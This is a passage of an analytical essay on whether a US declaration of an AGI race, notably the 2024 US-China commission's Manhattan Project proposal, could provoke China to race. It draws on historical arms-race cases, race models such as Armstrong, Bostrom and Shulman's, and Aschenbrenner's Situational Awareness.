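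Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, has always felt that it played some role in ending the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. A common version of that view is that the Soviet Union exhausted its economy trying to keep up. Podvig finds no evidence of this, because few of the Soviet projects were new and most never got beyond paper. He does think the speech did harm by strengthening Soviet officials who benefited from confrontation and making arms control harder.

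In terms of the earlier formula, the Soviet government was quite afraid of what the United States intended, but put a low probability on the weapon working soon. It also found that it could avert most of the loss without building its own Star Wars.

### The 1999 memo

On April 15, 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda wrote to a colleague that, despite the danger of biological and chemical weapons, he and his colleagues had noticed them only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" by constantly expressing worry. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa\`ida's Anthrax Program* reproduces the message.

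This is a description of the attention hazard by someone it affected. Fear of losing a race played no part. The warnings were part of a Western debate about the West's own defenses and were not addressed to al-Qaeda. Leitenberg (2006) argues that exaggeration of the bioterror threat began after a Japanese group released sarin, a nerve gas, in the Tokyo subway in 1995. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism*, a review essay whose title borrows Merton's phrase, points out that bioterrorism killed no US citizens in the twentieth century.

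How much the warnings mattered is uncertain. Harmouch (2026) traces al-Qaeda's weapons programs to a longstanding ambition and notes that Osama bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty. But Harmouch dates that ambition only to "years before" the attacks of 2001, so it could have come before or after the alarm that Leitenberg describes. Both accounts could be true, since a group that already wants terrible weapons may still need someone to point out a particular kind. Al-Zawahiri's account is one man's recollection, though he was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to invent it.

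### Why the responses differed

The Allies in 1942 and the United States in 1959 both already thought the weapon could be decisive, could not see what the other side was doing, and knew of no cheaper protection that they trusted. The Soviet Union in the 1980s had tried a similar technology and been disappointed, could follow the American program well enough to assess it, and had cheap countermeasures. Its leaders could also pursue arms talks instead of the defense industry's plans. Al-Qaeda differs from these cases because the warnings gave it an idea rather than a reason to be afraid.

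In the cases of the German bomb and the missile gap, the United States raced because it was wrong about a rival. They are better evidence against the commission's claim about China than for the prediction that Beijing would respond to it. Only SDI involved a rival government deciding how to respond to an American declaration about a new technology. The Soviet Union did not start a matching crash program, which a defender of the commission could fairly cite. The comparison is weaker if AGI has no equivalent of the cheap countermeasures to SDI, and a government that believed AGI would give a decisive advantage would probably assume that it has none.

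*Are you really in a race* describes a "bomber gap" in the mid-1950s, when American estimates put Soviet long-range bombers in the hundreds. The United States built its fleet up to more than 2,500 bombers, while the Soviets had only 30 of the feared M-4 model in 1956. The essay also describes President Nixon's 1969 announcement that the United States was giving up biological weapons. The United States did so, but the Soviet Union assumed that the Americans would cheat and, at least partly for that reason, built the largest bioweapons program in history. American intelligence has also underestimated the Soviet Union, once expecting it to need a decade to build an atomic bomb when it needed four years after the war.

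These four cases were chosen because they are well known, so they can show that claims about a race sometimes move a rival, but not how often. The effect of Khrushchev's words is also hard to separate from that of Sputnik, and the effect of Reagan's speech from that of the American missiles that arrived in Europe the same year. Historians have little to write about when a rival ignores a speech, so any list of famous cases will probably make declarations look more powerful than they are.

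## The first models and warnings about AI races, 2016 to 2020

Researchers were studying races to build advanced AI years before the commission proposed joining one. The model later writers cite most often is about how competitors treat safety once a race is under way.

### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report that a journal published in 2016, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team decides how much safety to give up for speed. The model has four main quantities:

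- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins, so a weak team can overtake a stronger one by cutting safety. This is easiest when µ is small, because capabilities then differ little. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster.

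Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This is plausible, since a laboratory can know its budget and staff without knowing how hard AI is to build. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and the reduction makes those wins riskier, which lowers its expected value by ε/*n*. The gain and loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*). If µ/(*en*) is 1 or more, every team chooses total safety.

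For two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 2, the formula gives *s* = 1, so neither team cuts safety. Now suppose each team learns only its own capability, which is 1.6 for A and 1.2 for B. In equilibrium, each sets its safety at half its capability, so A chooses 0.8 and B chooses 0.6. A wins because its capability minus its safety is 0.8, compared with 0.6 for B, and the chance of disaster is 20%.

If both capabilities are public, A can't keep its safety at 0.8, because B could then win by dropping its own to 0.39. B would take that gamble, since at maximum enmity it regards a victory for A as no better than a disaster. A therefore has to cut its safety to 0.4, the size of its lead, at which point B has nothing to gain by competing. The chance of disaster is then 60%.

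| What the teams know | A's safety | Risk with these two teams | Average risk over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 0.8 | 20% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 0.4 | 60% | 42% |

A wins in every row, and the most capable team wins in all three versions of the model, so cutting safety only makes a disaster more likely. An enmity close to 1 means roughly that lagging behind a rival seems unacceptable. Rendall and colleagues fear that officials in a real race who felt this way would tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI.

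Knowing a rival's capability sometimes lets a team be safer. If B's capability were 0.4, A's lead would be 1.2, and if A knew this it could choose total safety and still win. Without that knowledge, it would still run a 20% risk. Whether knowing the rival's capability raises or lowers the average risk depends on the other quantities, too. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 1, the average risk is 56% if teams know only their own capability and 42% if they know both. Armstrong and colleagues found that the risk was lowest in every case when teams knew neither, and called this an example of an information hazard.

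The leader's safety in the public case depends on how large it thinks its lead is. In a slight extension of the model, someone persuades A that B's capability is 1.5 when it is really 1.2. A now believes its lead is only 0.1 and cuts its safety to match, so the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 90%. A false claim that China is close behind could lead American laboratories to cut safety in the same way, even if nobody in Beijing heard it.

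Armstrong and colleagues thought people could reduce enmity, for example by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. In the case above, halving enmity lowers the average risk from 33% to 19% if teams know only their own capability, and from 42% to 23% if they also know each other's. Having five teams instead of two raises the risk to 67% at either level of knowledge, and to 60% even if teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. Keeping capabilities secret might also help, but they noted that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs.

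For the dispute over the commission, the model's largest omission is a team that has not entered. The number of teams is fixed, they are all running, and success is worth the same to each of them. An indifferent rival has no place in it. Nor do the teams send messages, so there is nothing in the model that corresponds to a declaration. It can only help to estimate the harm if a declaration does bring someone in. A lone team has nobody to outrun and no reason to cut safety. If a second team joins on the terms above and the two know each other's capabilities, the average risk goes from zero to 42%. (The United States has several competing AI companies, so the real starting point is not zero.)

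The assumption that racing reduces safety soon became standard. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) listed unsafe development races among the social conditions that make an AI catastrophe more likely, and warned that even teams that understood the danger might divert resources from safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites Armstrong and colleagues for the same assumption and argues that racing also makes opponents more likely to race, an effect their model leaves out.

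Other researchers changed the model's rules. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the race takes many rounds, players who skip safety move faster, and the resulting setback falls on the player who took the risk instead of harming everyone as it does in the original model. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) built on the version of the original model in which capabilities are public to study a promise by AI firms to share extreme profits.

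Later work gives less support to the result about information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. The two results are compatible because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their level of safety only once and have no agreement to maintain.

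*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people playing a race game responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. This resembles the case where teams know only their own capability and weaker teams take fewer precautions. However, the experiment did not test how governments would behave, or whether people would choose to enter a race, since the players had already agreed to play.

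### The language of racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Armstrong and colleagues thanked for discussions of their model, later studied how people talk about AI races. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), he and Stephen Cave observed that race rhetoric was spreading and partly reflected real changes. Companies were competing for a small pool of researchers, and states such as China had announced ambitious goals for AI leadership.

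The 2018 paper "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage: Rhetoric and Risks" distinguished the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race. A race can lead developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and it can make conflict more likely. According to the AI Now Institute, a research organization, the paper also warned of deeper mutual suspicion and even of cyberattacks or the targeting of AI personnel. It treated victory as a danger too, since even a race without accidents would leave one group holding a very powerful technology.

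Race rhetoric can do harm before anyone has started racing. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which draws on their distinction, describes a climate of recklessness and win-or-lose thinking in which researchers come to see ethical considerations as "impediments". This climate makes precautions and dialogue between research groups less likely, whether the race is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality".

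*Killer Apps* (2019), an essay for a policy audience from the American security think tank CNAS, argued that falling behind in AI was less dangerous to each country than a widespread belief in a race, which could push everyone to deploy unsafe systems. By then Vladimir Putin had said that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and more than a dozen governments had announced national AI initiatives.

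Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested presenting AI development in ways that would encourage collaboration and responsible progress instead. One example is "AI for Global Good", a theme at a 2017 United Nations telecommunications summit. Such language might build confidence between governments in an assurance game, but it would change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued their case but did not measure how strongly rhetoric affects what governments do.

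This early idea is the closest to the later objection to the commission. Three months before the commission reported, Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, warned that us-versus-them language wins government support at home but gives China an incentive to join an arms race. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports on Cambridge essays warning that the framing can become self-fulfilling. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote about the technology industry's part in promoting that language. A passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) goes further and calls the US-China race largely a fiction, arguing that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

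### The runway

Levin and Maas (2020) argued in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* that the state of the science determines when a government would find a crash program worth its cost, a question that neither the model nor the warnings about language had answered. In 1932, the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew how to divide the problem into parts. By 1942 physicists had learned how to do this, so funding could produce progress on many parts at once.

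They called this property of a problem its surface area. Teams can work in parallel on a problem with a large surface area, but when the surface area is small, progress depends on a few exceptional people having ideas in the right order, and hiring thousands more scientists hardly helps. A "runway" to AGI would exist once the key theoretical breakthroughs had been made and the remaining questions were clear enough for a massive engineering effort to reach AGI within several years. That effort might take about three and a half years, the length of the Manhattan Project, or at most eight, the length of the Apollo program, instead of more than a decade.

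A project that took the same share of GDP as those two programs did at their peak would have cost about $80 billion a year in 2020. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, cost about $475 million a year to build.

Levin and Maas considered three possibilities. The field might be approaching a runway, which they thought most likely. It might already be on one without most people realizing it, for example if making existing systems much larger was enough to reach AGI. Or there might never be a runway, because AGI would depend on one last theoretical discovery that more funding could not speed up. The commission's proposal makes sense only if there is a runway and the United States has reached it or soon will.

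Governments can misjudge this. From 1983 to 1993, the US Defense Department's research agency spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative, which pursued something like AGI with a very primitive understanding of what it would take. In 2020, Levin and Maas saw no sign that any government believed it was on a runway. No AI laboratory had even a multibillion-dollar annual budget, and there were no credible rumors of a secret national program.

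Levin and Maas worried that this calm was misleading. While AGI seems distant, governments give up little by cooperating, and cheating brings only modest gains, such as better tools for cyberwarfare. Governments that look committed to restraint may only have concluded that a sprint to build AGI would fail. Once a sprint seems feasible, a decisive advantage seems to be within reach of anyone who pays for one. Each government can also reason that if it can sprint, so can the other side, and start at once even if it is not sure a sprint would succeed. They thought this could happen even if no government would have wanted AGI for aggression or domination.

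In the earlier payoff table, they expected a runway to raise the payoff for racing alone until an assurance game became a prisoner's dilemma. They expected this shift to be sudden only if a few breakthroughs opened up the problem. If AGI comes through steady increases in computing power instead, governments may see it approaching for years and adjust gradually. A runway would also end the ignorance that kept teams safe in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because a team with a roadmap knows much better how capable it is.

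### A declaration as a sign of the runway

Levin and Maas proposed watching what governments and laboratories do, since outsiders can't see everything they know. If a laboratory suddenly seeks far more money, it has probably found a way to use it. If a government abruptly makes its AI policy more nationalistic, or funds opaque partnerships with companies, it may think it has reached the runway. A declaration is easier to notice than any of these. A rival learns from it that the speaker intends to race, and may also infer that the speaker has reason to believe a race can now be won.

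A rival should learn less from this if the speaker would often say it without a runway. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 10% chance that the runway has been reached, and then sees one of the following. The percentages are invented.

| What Beijing sees | Chance of seeing it if there is a runway | Chance if there is not | Beijing's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An advisory commission calls for a race | 60% | 40% | 14% |
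| The president announces a race | 60% | 20% | 25% |
| Congress spends $80 billion on it | 50% | 2% | 74% |

The first row is 0.1 × 0.6 ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4), and the other rows use the same formula. On these numbers, the commission's report changes Beijing's estimate only slightly, because a panel whose job is to worry about China might well call for a race whatever the state of the science. Funding the program on this scale would change the estimate much more, since a government is unlikely to waste that much on a project it expects to fail.

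Levin and Maas wanted researchers to develop public measures of how close AI research is to the "runway", the stage at which a Manhattan Project-style effort could greatly speed up the development of AGI. They recognized that such measures could be an information hazard, but thought they were probably better than leaving governments to guess in private. Good public measures would also make Washington's declarations less informative to Beijing, which could check the state of the science for itself.

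## The calls for a national AGI program, 2023 to November 2024

Three years after Levin and Maas wrote about the runway, people outside the US government were publicly asking it for a "Manhattan Project" for AI, but they disagreed about the project's purpose. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, noted that the phrase could mean a program to advance AI or one to keep its development within guardrails. Poneman is a former deputy secretary of energy, and the Department of Energy inherited the original project's laboratories. A rival has much less reason to feel threatened if it hears about a safety program rather than a race.

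### A crash program for safety

In May 2023, Samuel Hammond, an economist at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argued for a safety program in Politico's *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety*. The White House had just called in technology executives to press them about the safety of their new AI systems. Hammond wrote about a more distant concern, that a superintelligent machine might work against its makers.

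Hammond thought there was little time. In a follow-up post for the Foundation for American Innovation, *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), he cited Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts. Two years earlier, its forecasters had expected "weak" AGI, able to compete with a typical college-educated person on most tasks, in about 2040. Now they expected it in 2026, and a stronger version that could also control robots about five years after that. Hammond expected such systems to automate AI research, and superintelligence to come next.

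Hammond viewed the technology much as the later advocates of a race did, but he drew a different conclusion. His project had five functions, including government-owned data centers with no connection to outside networks and coordination among the leading laboratories. He kept the urgency and tight security of the original Manhattan Project, but he wanted to guard against the AI itself rather than a foreign enemy.

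A few days later, Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) proposed a "San Francisco Project", named after the industry's home city. The project would gather the best minds of a generation to work out how to build AI safely before anyone built AGI.

A call for a safety program can still draw a rival's attention. It might strengthen the rival's belief in the prize, but it gives the rival little reason to fear the speaker more, and in the earlier formula, belief in the prize alone did not start a program. The call might even make the prize less attractive, since it argues that nobody yet knows how to control what the winner would build.

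### Aschenbrenner's "The Project"

The best-known argument for a national program to build superintelligence is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". *America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 paper on how to secure such a program, reports that people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years and that Aschenbrenner brought it to the mainstream.

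He set out his plan in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*. He insisted that his main claim was a prediction, that the US government would take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028 whether or not anyone liked the idea. But he also thought it should, and that it should start early. His argument can be written as a chain of premises:

1. AGI is likely within a few years.
2. Takeoff will be fast, because huge numbers of AGIs will do AI research and make a decade's progress in a year.
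3. Superintelligence will be decisive in war, where a lead of a few months could settle the outcome.
4. China will compete for it, by stealing American work as well as by doing its own.
5. Private companies can't protect superintelligence from a foreign state, should not command it, and will be too busy competing to make it safe.
6. A government can do these things, or at least has a better chance.

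Therefore the United States needs a government project, and the sooner it starts, the better.

The first three premises are the beliefs about takeoff that make coming second look intolerable. A reader who expects a slow takeoff can accept everything Aschenbrenner wrote about the weaknesses of private companies and still think ordinary regulation would be enough. Aschenbrenner himself thought regulation might be appropriate if AI developed more slowly.

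Much of the fourth and fifth premises comes from his chapter on locking down the laboratories. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. According to the chapter summaries in BMann Consulting's *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner thought protecting the weights and the secrets behind them from foreign states would take "an immense effort", and that the laboratories were not on track to do it. In "The Project", he doubted that a company could manage it alone. Researchers would need extreme vetting, constant monitoring and rooms approved for classified work, and the data centers would need physical protection. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further and claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory already.

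Aschenbrenner thought security alone was enough to justify a government project. Security is a good reason to lock down the laboratories, but it doesn't by itself justify speeding them up. If China can copy whatever they produce, faster American research mostly gives China better models to steal, much as Bostrom warned about leaks. Speed and security are compatible only if security comes first, which is partly why Aschenbrenner wanted the government to step in a couple of years before the intelligence explosion rather than during it.

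To argue against private command of superintelligence, Aschenbrenner asked readers to imagine Elon Musk in control of the nuclear arsenal. He warned that a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government without the help of employees, because AI would have replaced most of them. He trusted government more because laws, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained it for centuries. But his point about employees also applies to generals, since a president whose forces consisted mainly of obedient AI would need fewer people to go along with an illegal order.

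Aschenbrenner's chapter "The Free World Must Prevail" argues that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage and that China "isn't at all out of the game yet". "The Project" adds a forecast that by the time Washington took AGI seriously, in 2026 or 2027, the Chinese Communist Party would probably "have taken notice and launched a formidable AGI effort". Aschenbrenner treated the Chinese effort as parallel to the American one, not as a response to it. Yet he expected Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, which Beijing would almost certainly notice. The American program could therefore help provoke the Chinese effort he predicted, as the commission's critics fear.

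#### How it would work

Aschenbrenner expected the Project to resemble the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, without necessarily nationalizing the AI companies. It might be a joint venture between the government, the AI laboratories and the big cloud companies. The laboratories would "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would then move to a secure site. He considered this arrangement unusually private compared with nuclear weapons, which private companies may help make but never possess in finished form.

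A national AGI program would cost far more than the Manhattan Project did. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, The New Atlantis' review of Aschenbrenner's essays, repeats his estimate that the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would be about $100 billion a year today. Even one trillion dollars in a single year would be ten times that. As a precedent for spending so much so suddenly, Aschenbrenner cited the spring of 2020, when Congress went from ignoring Covid to appropriating more than 10% of GDP within weeks.

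He did not want to copy the Manhattan Project's secrecy toward elected officials, and suggested that the Senate confirm The Project's senior officials. The research would be secret, but the program's existence could not be.

Aschenbrenner also proposed a way to reduce the incentive to race. A close alliance of democracies would build superintelligence together, much as Britain and the United States pooled their nuclear work under the secret Quebec Agreement. The alliance would then offer other countries, including non-democracies, a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to attack them with superintelligence. In return, those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules.

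In the earlier payoff table, this offer would raise the value of holding back while the other side races, which is the outcome each side fears most. But the alliance would have to keep its promise after winning, when nobody could force it to. A rival might reasonably doubt the offer unless the alliance gave up something valuable in advance.

### The draft order

In July 2024, The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024) reported on an executive order that allies of Donald Trump were drafting in case he returned to office. The order would start a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology and begin an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations". "Industry-led" agencies would evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries.

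The Benton Institute's *Trump allies draft AI order to launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for defense* notes that one section of the draft was titled "Make America First in AI", and contrasts the plan with the Biden administration's order of the previous year, which relied on emergency powers. The reported plan called for a series of military projects rather than a crash program with a single goal, and it did not single out AGI. By the summer of 2024, "Manhattan Project" could simply mean a lot of government support for military AI and fewer rules for the companies making it.

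### What the commission proposed

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its report on November 19, 2024, two weeks after Trump won the election. It made 32 recommendations and named ten as the most important. The first of the ten was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring ...".

The wording comes from *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's report. The chapter defines AGI by two different standards, being "as good as" humans and being able to "surpass the sharpest human minds". A system that only equaled people at everything would meet the first standard but not the second, so Congress could have funded the program without knowing when it would be finished.

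The commission recommended two specific actions:

- **Multiyear contracts.** Congress would give the executive branch broad authority, with "associated funding", to sign contracts lasting several years with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies, among others. The scale would be whatever "U.S. AGI leadership" required.
- **A DX rating.** Congress would direct the secretary of defense to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" the top rating under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which lets the government move its own orders to the front of the line. A supplier with a DX-rated order for chips or electrical equipment must generally fill it before any order with a lower rating or none.

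The recommendation included no budget, deadline, or lead agency, and it did not mention safety or secrecy. In the same chapter, the commission asked for a detailed supply-chain roadmap for quantum technology, but nothing similar for AGI. The program looks more like a very large purchasing arrangement with companies already trying to build AGI than like the Manhattan Project.

Even so, it was the only one of the four proposals that came from an official body and had racing as its stated purpose. The Washington Times (2024) described it as a plan to develop AI that would surpass anything China had created.

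#### The commissioners' reasons

The chapter's argument is about technology in general. It states that the country that leads in key technologies, "particularly those with first mover advantages", will tip the balance of power in its favor. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, similarly told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change have often shifted the global balance of power.

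In the introduction to its report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission says that China wants to replace the United States as the leading global power, and that Xi Jinping has gathered so much personal authority that hardly anyone could talk him out of a reckless decision. On this view, China is closer to the aggressor of Jervis' deterrence model than to the frightened neighbor of his spiral model, and reassuring it would be pointless or counterproductive.

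Domestic politics also favored the proposal. Axios, which interviewed two of the commissioners in early 2025, described broad support in both parties for outcompeting China. Neither Congress nor the new administration planned much regulation of AI at the time.

The commission did not estimate when AGI might arrive, discuss takeoff, or explain why a lead in AGI would last long enough to matter. Aschenbrenner had offered speculative answers to these questions. Without similar answers, it is hard to see why AGI, but not quantum computing, needed a crash program.

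### The evidence that China was racing

More than 20 pages of the chapter are about AI. They contain plenty of evidence that China wanted to lead in AI, but AGI comes up only in the recommendation. The table gives some of the main findings.

| Area | Chinese effort | Chinese position |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Over $150 billion in state-led investment since 2014 | About five years behind the leaders in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips |
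| Computing power | A plan to expand it by about half from 2023 to 2025 | Behind the United States |
| AI models | About 50 companies developing them | One to two years behind by most estimates, though some analysts judged two models close to GPT-4 |
| Researchers | More than 2,000 new undergraduate AI programs since 2018 | 12% of the world's elite AI researchers, up from under 3% in 2019, against 57% in the United States |
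| Military | 119 AI-related contracts among nearly 2,000 from part of 2020 | Uses similar to the American military's, above all autonomous vehicles |

The chapter's own summary was that China was having "mixed success". It also described conditions that fit poorly with a crash program. The head of Baidu, one of the country's largest AI companies, complained that China had too many language models and was wasting computing power on them. A government racing to build AGI would presumably have pooled that computing power, as Aschenbrenner wanted Washington to do. Regulators also required companies to prepare at least 20,000 questions to test whether a chatbot's answers were politically safe.

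The commission based the chapter partly on a hearing it held in February 2024. *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2024) lists the witnesses. The chapter cites witnesses Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of the RAND Corporation on AI-written propaganda and Ngor Luong of a Georgetown University research center on Chinese research funding, but neither citation concerns AGI.

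A defender of the commission could reasonably make two replies. The first is that China may not have needed a program with "AGI" in its name, because an AGI program would also pay for bigger models, better chips and more data centers. That is true, but a country that only wanted better factories and surveillance would find them useful too, so this evidence can't show which goal China had. The second is that the commissioners received classified briefings and could put sensitive findings in a classified annex. They may have known more than they published, but outsiders can't tell.

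Two passages in the chapter support the critics. In the first, the commission attributed China's long history of state technology programs partly to a fear of domination by technologically superior foreign powers. Those programs included Project 596, which produced China's atomic bomb in 1964. In the second, it reported that Chinese commentators call 2017 their "Sputnik moment" because Google's AlphaGo program beat China's best player at the board game Go. Two months after the match, the Chinese government published its plan to lead the world in AI. A plan of that size was probably under way before the match, so the match may have added urgency more than it changed anyone's mind. Still, the commission's own account gave it some reason to ask how Beijing would react to an American race for AGI, and it didn't do so in the chapter.

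### The four proposals compared

| | Hammond, May 2023 | Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Draft order, July 2024 | Commission, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who runs it** | Government, working with the leading laboratories | Government, in a joint venture with laboratories and cloud companies | Government for the military projects, "industry-led" agencies for evaluation and security | Executive branch, through contracts with companies |
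| **Secret or open** | Open program, isolated data centers | Known to Congress, with secret research | Not specified in press reports | Openly proposed, with nothing on secrecy |
| **Money** | Public money for data centers | Trillions of dollars | No reported figure | No budget named |
| **Purpose** | Make AI safe before AGI arrives | Build superintelligence first and survive the takeoff | Better military technology and lighter regulation | Reach AGI first |
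| **Assumed Chinese behavior** | Not essential to the argument | Steals American work and probably starts its own large effort | Foreign adversaries threaten American AI systems | Seeks to lead in AI and overtake the United States |

Only Aschenbrenner's and the commission's proposals clearly call for a race to AGI or beyond. Aschenbrenner wrote as a private citizen, so only the commission's was a declaration. Hammond's proposal is the hardest to interpret from abroad. A suspicious official in Beijing could see government-owned data centers, guarded and cut off from the internet, as a weapons program presented as safety research.

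### The case for a crash program

The commission gave few arguments for its proposal, so the best case for it has to draw on Aschenbrenner and the theory of races. The first premise is that China may race whatever Americans say. Chinese officials can see chatbots improve, read scientific papers and watch companies spend heavily on chips, so they would learn little more from a president's speech. If there is an 80% chance that Beijing will start a crash program within a few years anyway, a declaration could cause the race only in the other 20% of cases, although it could still make the race start earlier or go faster in the rest.

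Washington could also have reason to race without being sure that China will. In the earlier payoff table, when losing meant domination by the winner, a state did better by holding back only if it was more than 80% confident that the other side would hold back too. Few American officials could honestly say they are that confident about Beijing. The Allies reasoned similarly about a German atomic bomb.

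China's shortage of advanced chips is only partly reassuring. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pointed out that national security uses probably need only a fraction of the computing power that the commercial market does. A country that can't supply millions of customers might still be able to supply one military project. (Training AGI could need far more computing power than the military uses the commission had in mind.)

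#### A lead buys time for safety

The second argument, that a larger lead leaves more time for safety, is the most likely to appeal to people who fear AI itself. Aschenbrenner imagined officials in the middle of an intelligence explosion with ambiguous safety tests, deciding whether to delay the next training run by three months. He described such a delay as having to "spend some of our lead". If they are a year ahead, the delay uses up a quarter of their lead. If they are only two months ahead, it puts them in second place, so they will probably go ahead with the run and hope it is safe.

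Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports his argument, because when capabilities are public the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. Merging the American laboratories would also lower the risk in the model by reducing the number of competitors, since the companies would no longer have to cut corners on safety to keep up with each other.

This is probably the strongest argument for a national project, but it depends on two things that advocates can't promise. The program has to speed up the United States more than it speeds up China, and the people in charge have to be willing to use the lead to slow down. Qian's interviews in Washington are discouraging on the second point. The merger argument depends less on either condition, because a merger would help with safety even if the American lead stayed the same.

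#### Democracies have to ask for the money

Someone who accepts that declarations are risky might still think they are unavoidable. Under the US Constitution, Congress must appropriate a program's money, and its members want to know what they are paying for. President Roosevelt could hide the Manhattan Project from most of them because the country was at war and the project was small next to the rest of the military budget. A program costing a trillion dollars a year would be larger than the entire peacetime defense budget. Its power plants and data centers would need permits, and many of its contractors would have to report their earnings to shareholders.

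Whether a smaller program could stay secret is a separate question. But if a program on Aschenbrenner's scale must be public, the realistic alternative to a declared program is no program, and the harm done by the declaration counts as a harm of the program itself. An advocate would then say that the extra money and the merger of the laboratories outweigh whatever extra effort they provoke in China. The advocate would thus be rejecting the fourth premise of the objection, that the declaring state ends up worse off.

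The argument shows that a democracy has to give a public reason for spending so much, but it doesn't show that the reason has to be a race. Congress could pay for data centers, security and safety research on the grounds Hammond gave, without mentioning China. Advocates of a race would answer that fear of China is what gets votes, and they may be right, since it was among the few things both parties agreed on in 2024. In that case, the argument most likely to persuade Congress to fund the program would also be the most likely to alarm Beijing.

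## The objection and the replies, November 2024 to 2026

Critics first checked the commission's evidence that China was racing to build AGI. Within weeks, other writers had explained in some detail how the commission's proposal might lead China to start racing.

### A check of the evidence

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely found no support for this claim in the commission's 793-page report, and Helberg did not answer his request for comment. The newsletter essay *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, from Hyperdimensional, found the commission's summary of US-China competition in AI reasonably thorough, but found no justification for the first proposal on its list.

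Lovely then looked at Beijing's public statements. China's 2017 AI plan aimed to lead the world by 2030, a goal American hawks often quote. It also set a target of one trillion yuan for the size of the AI industry, about $190 billion by Lovely's conversion. Market forecasts in 2024 put China's AI market in 2030 at $155 billion and America's at $224 billion, so the target was roughly what analysts expected. A government that thought AGI would transform its economy would presumably have aimed higher. But a plan from 2017, before ChatGPT, is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted in 2024.

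Lovely also found technical mistakes. The commission referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and called OpenAI a model when it is a company. These mistakes suggest that the commission did not know the subject well, but they aren't evidence about what China was doing. Lovely accepted that China might be rushing to build AGI, but argued that if the commission had solid evidence, it should have included it in the report. He compared the episode to the missile gap and noted that OpenAI's chief lobbyist had just warned of a "compute gap".

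### Reports from visitors to China

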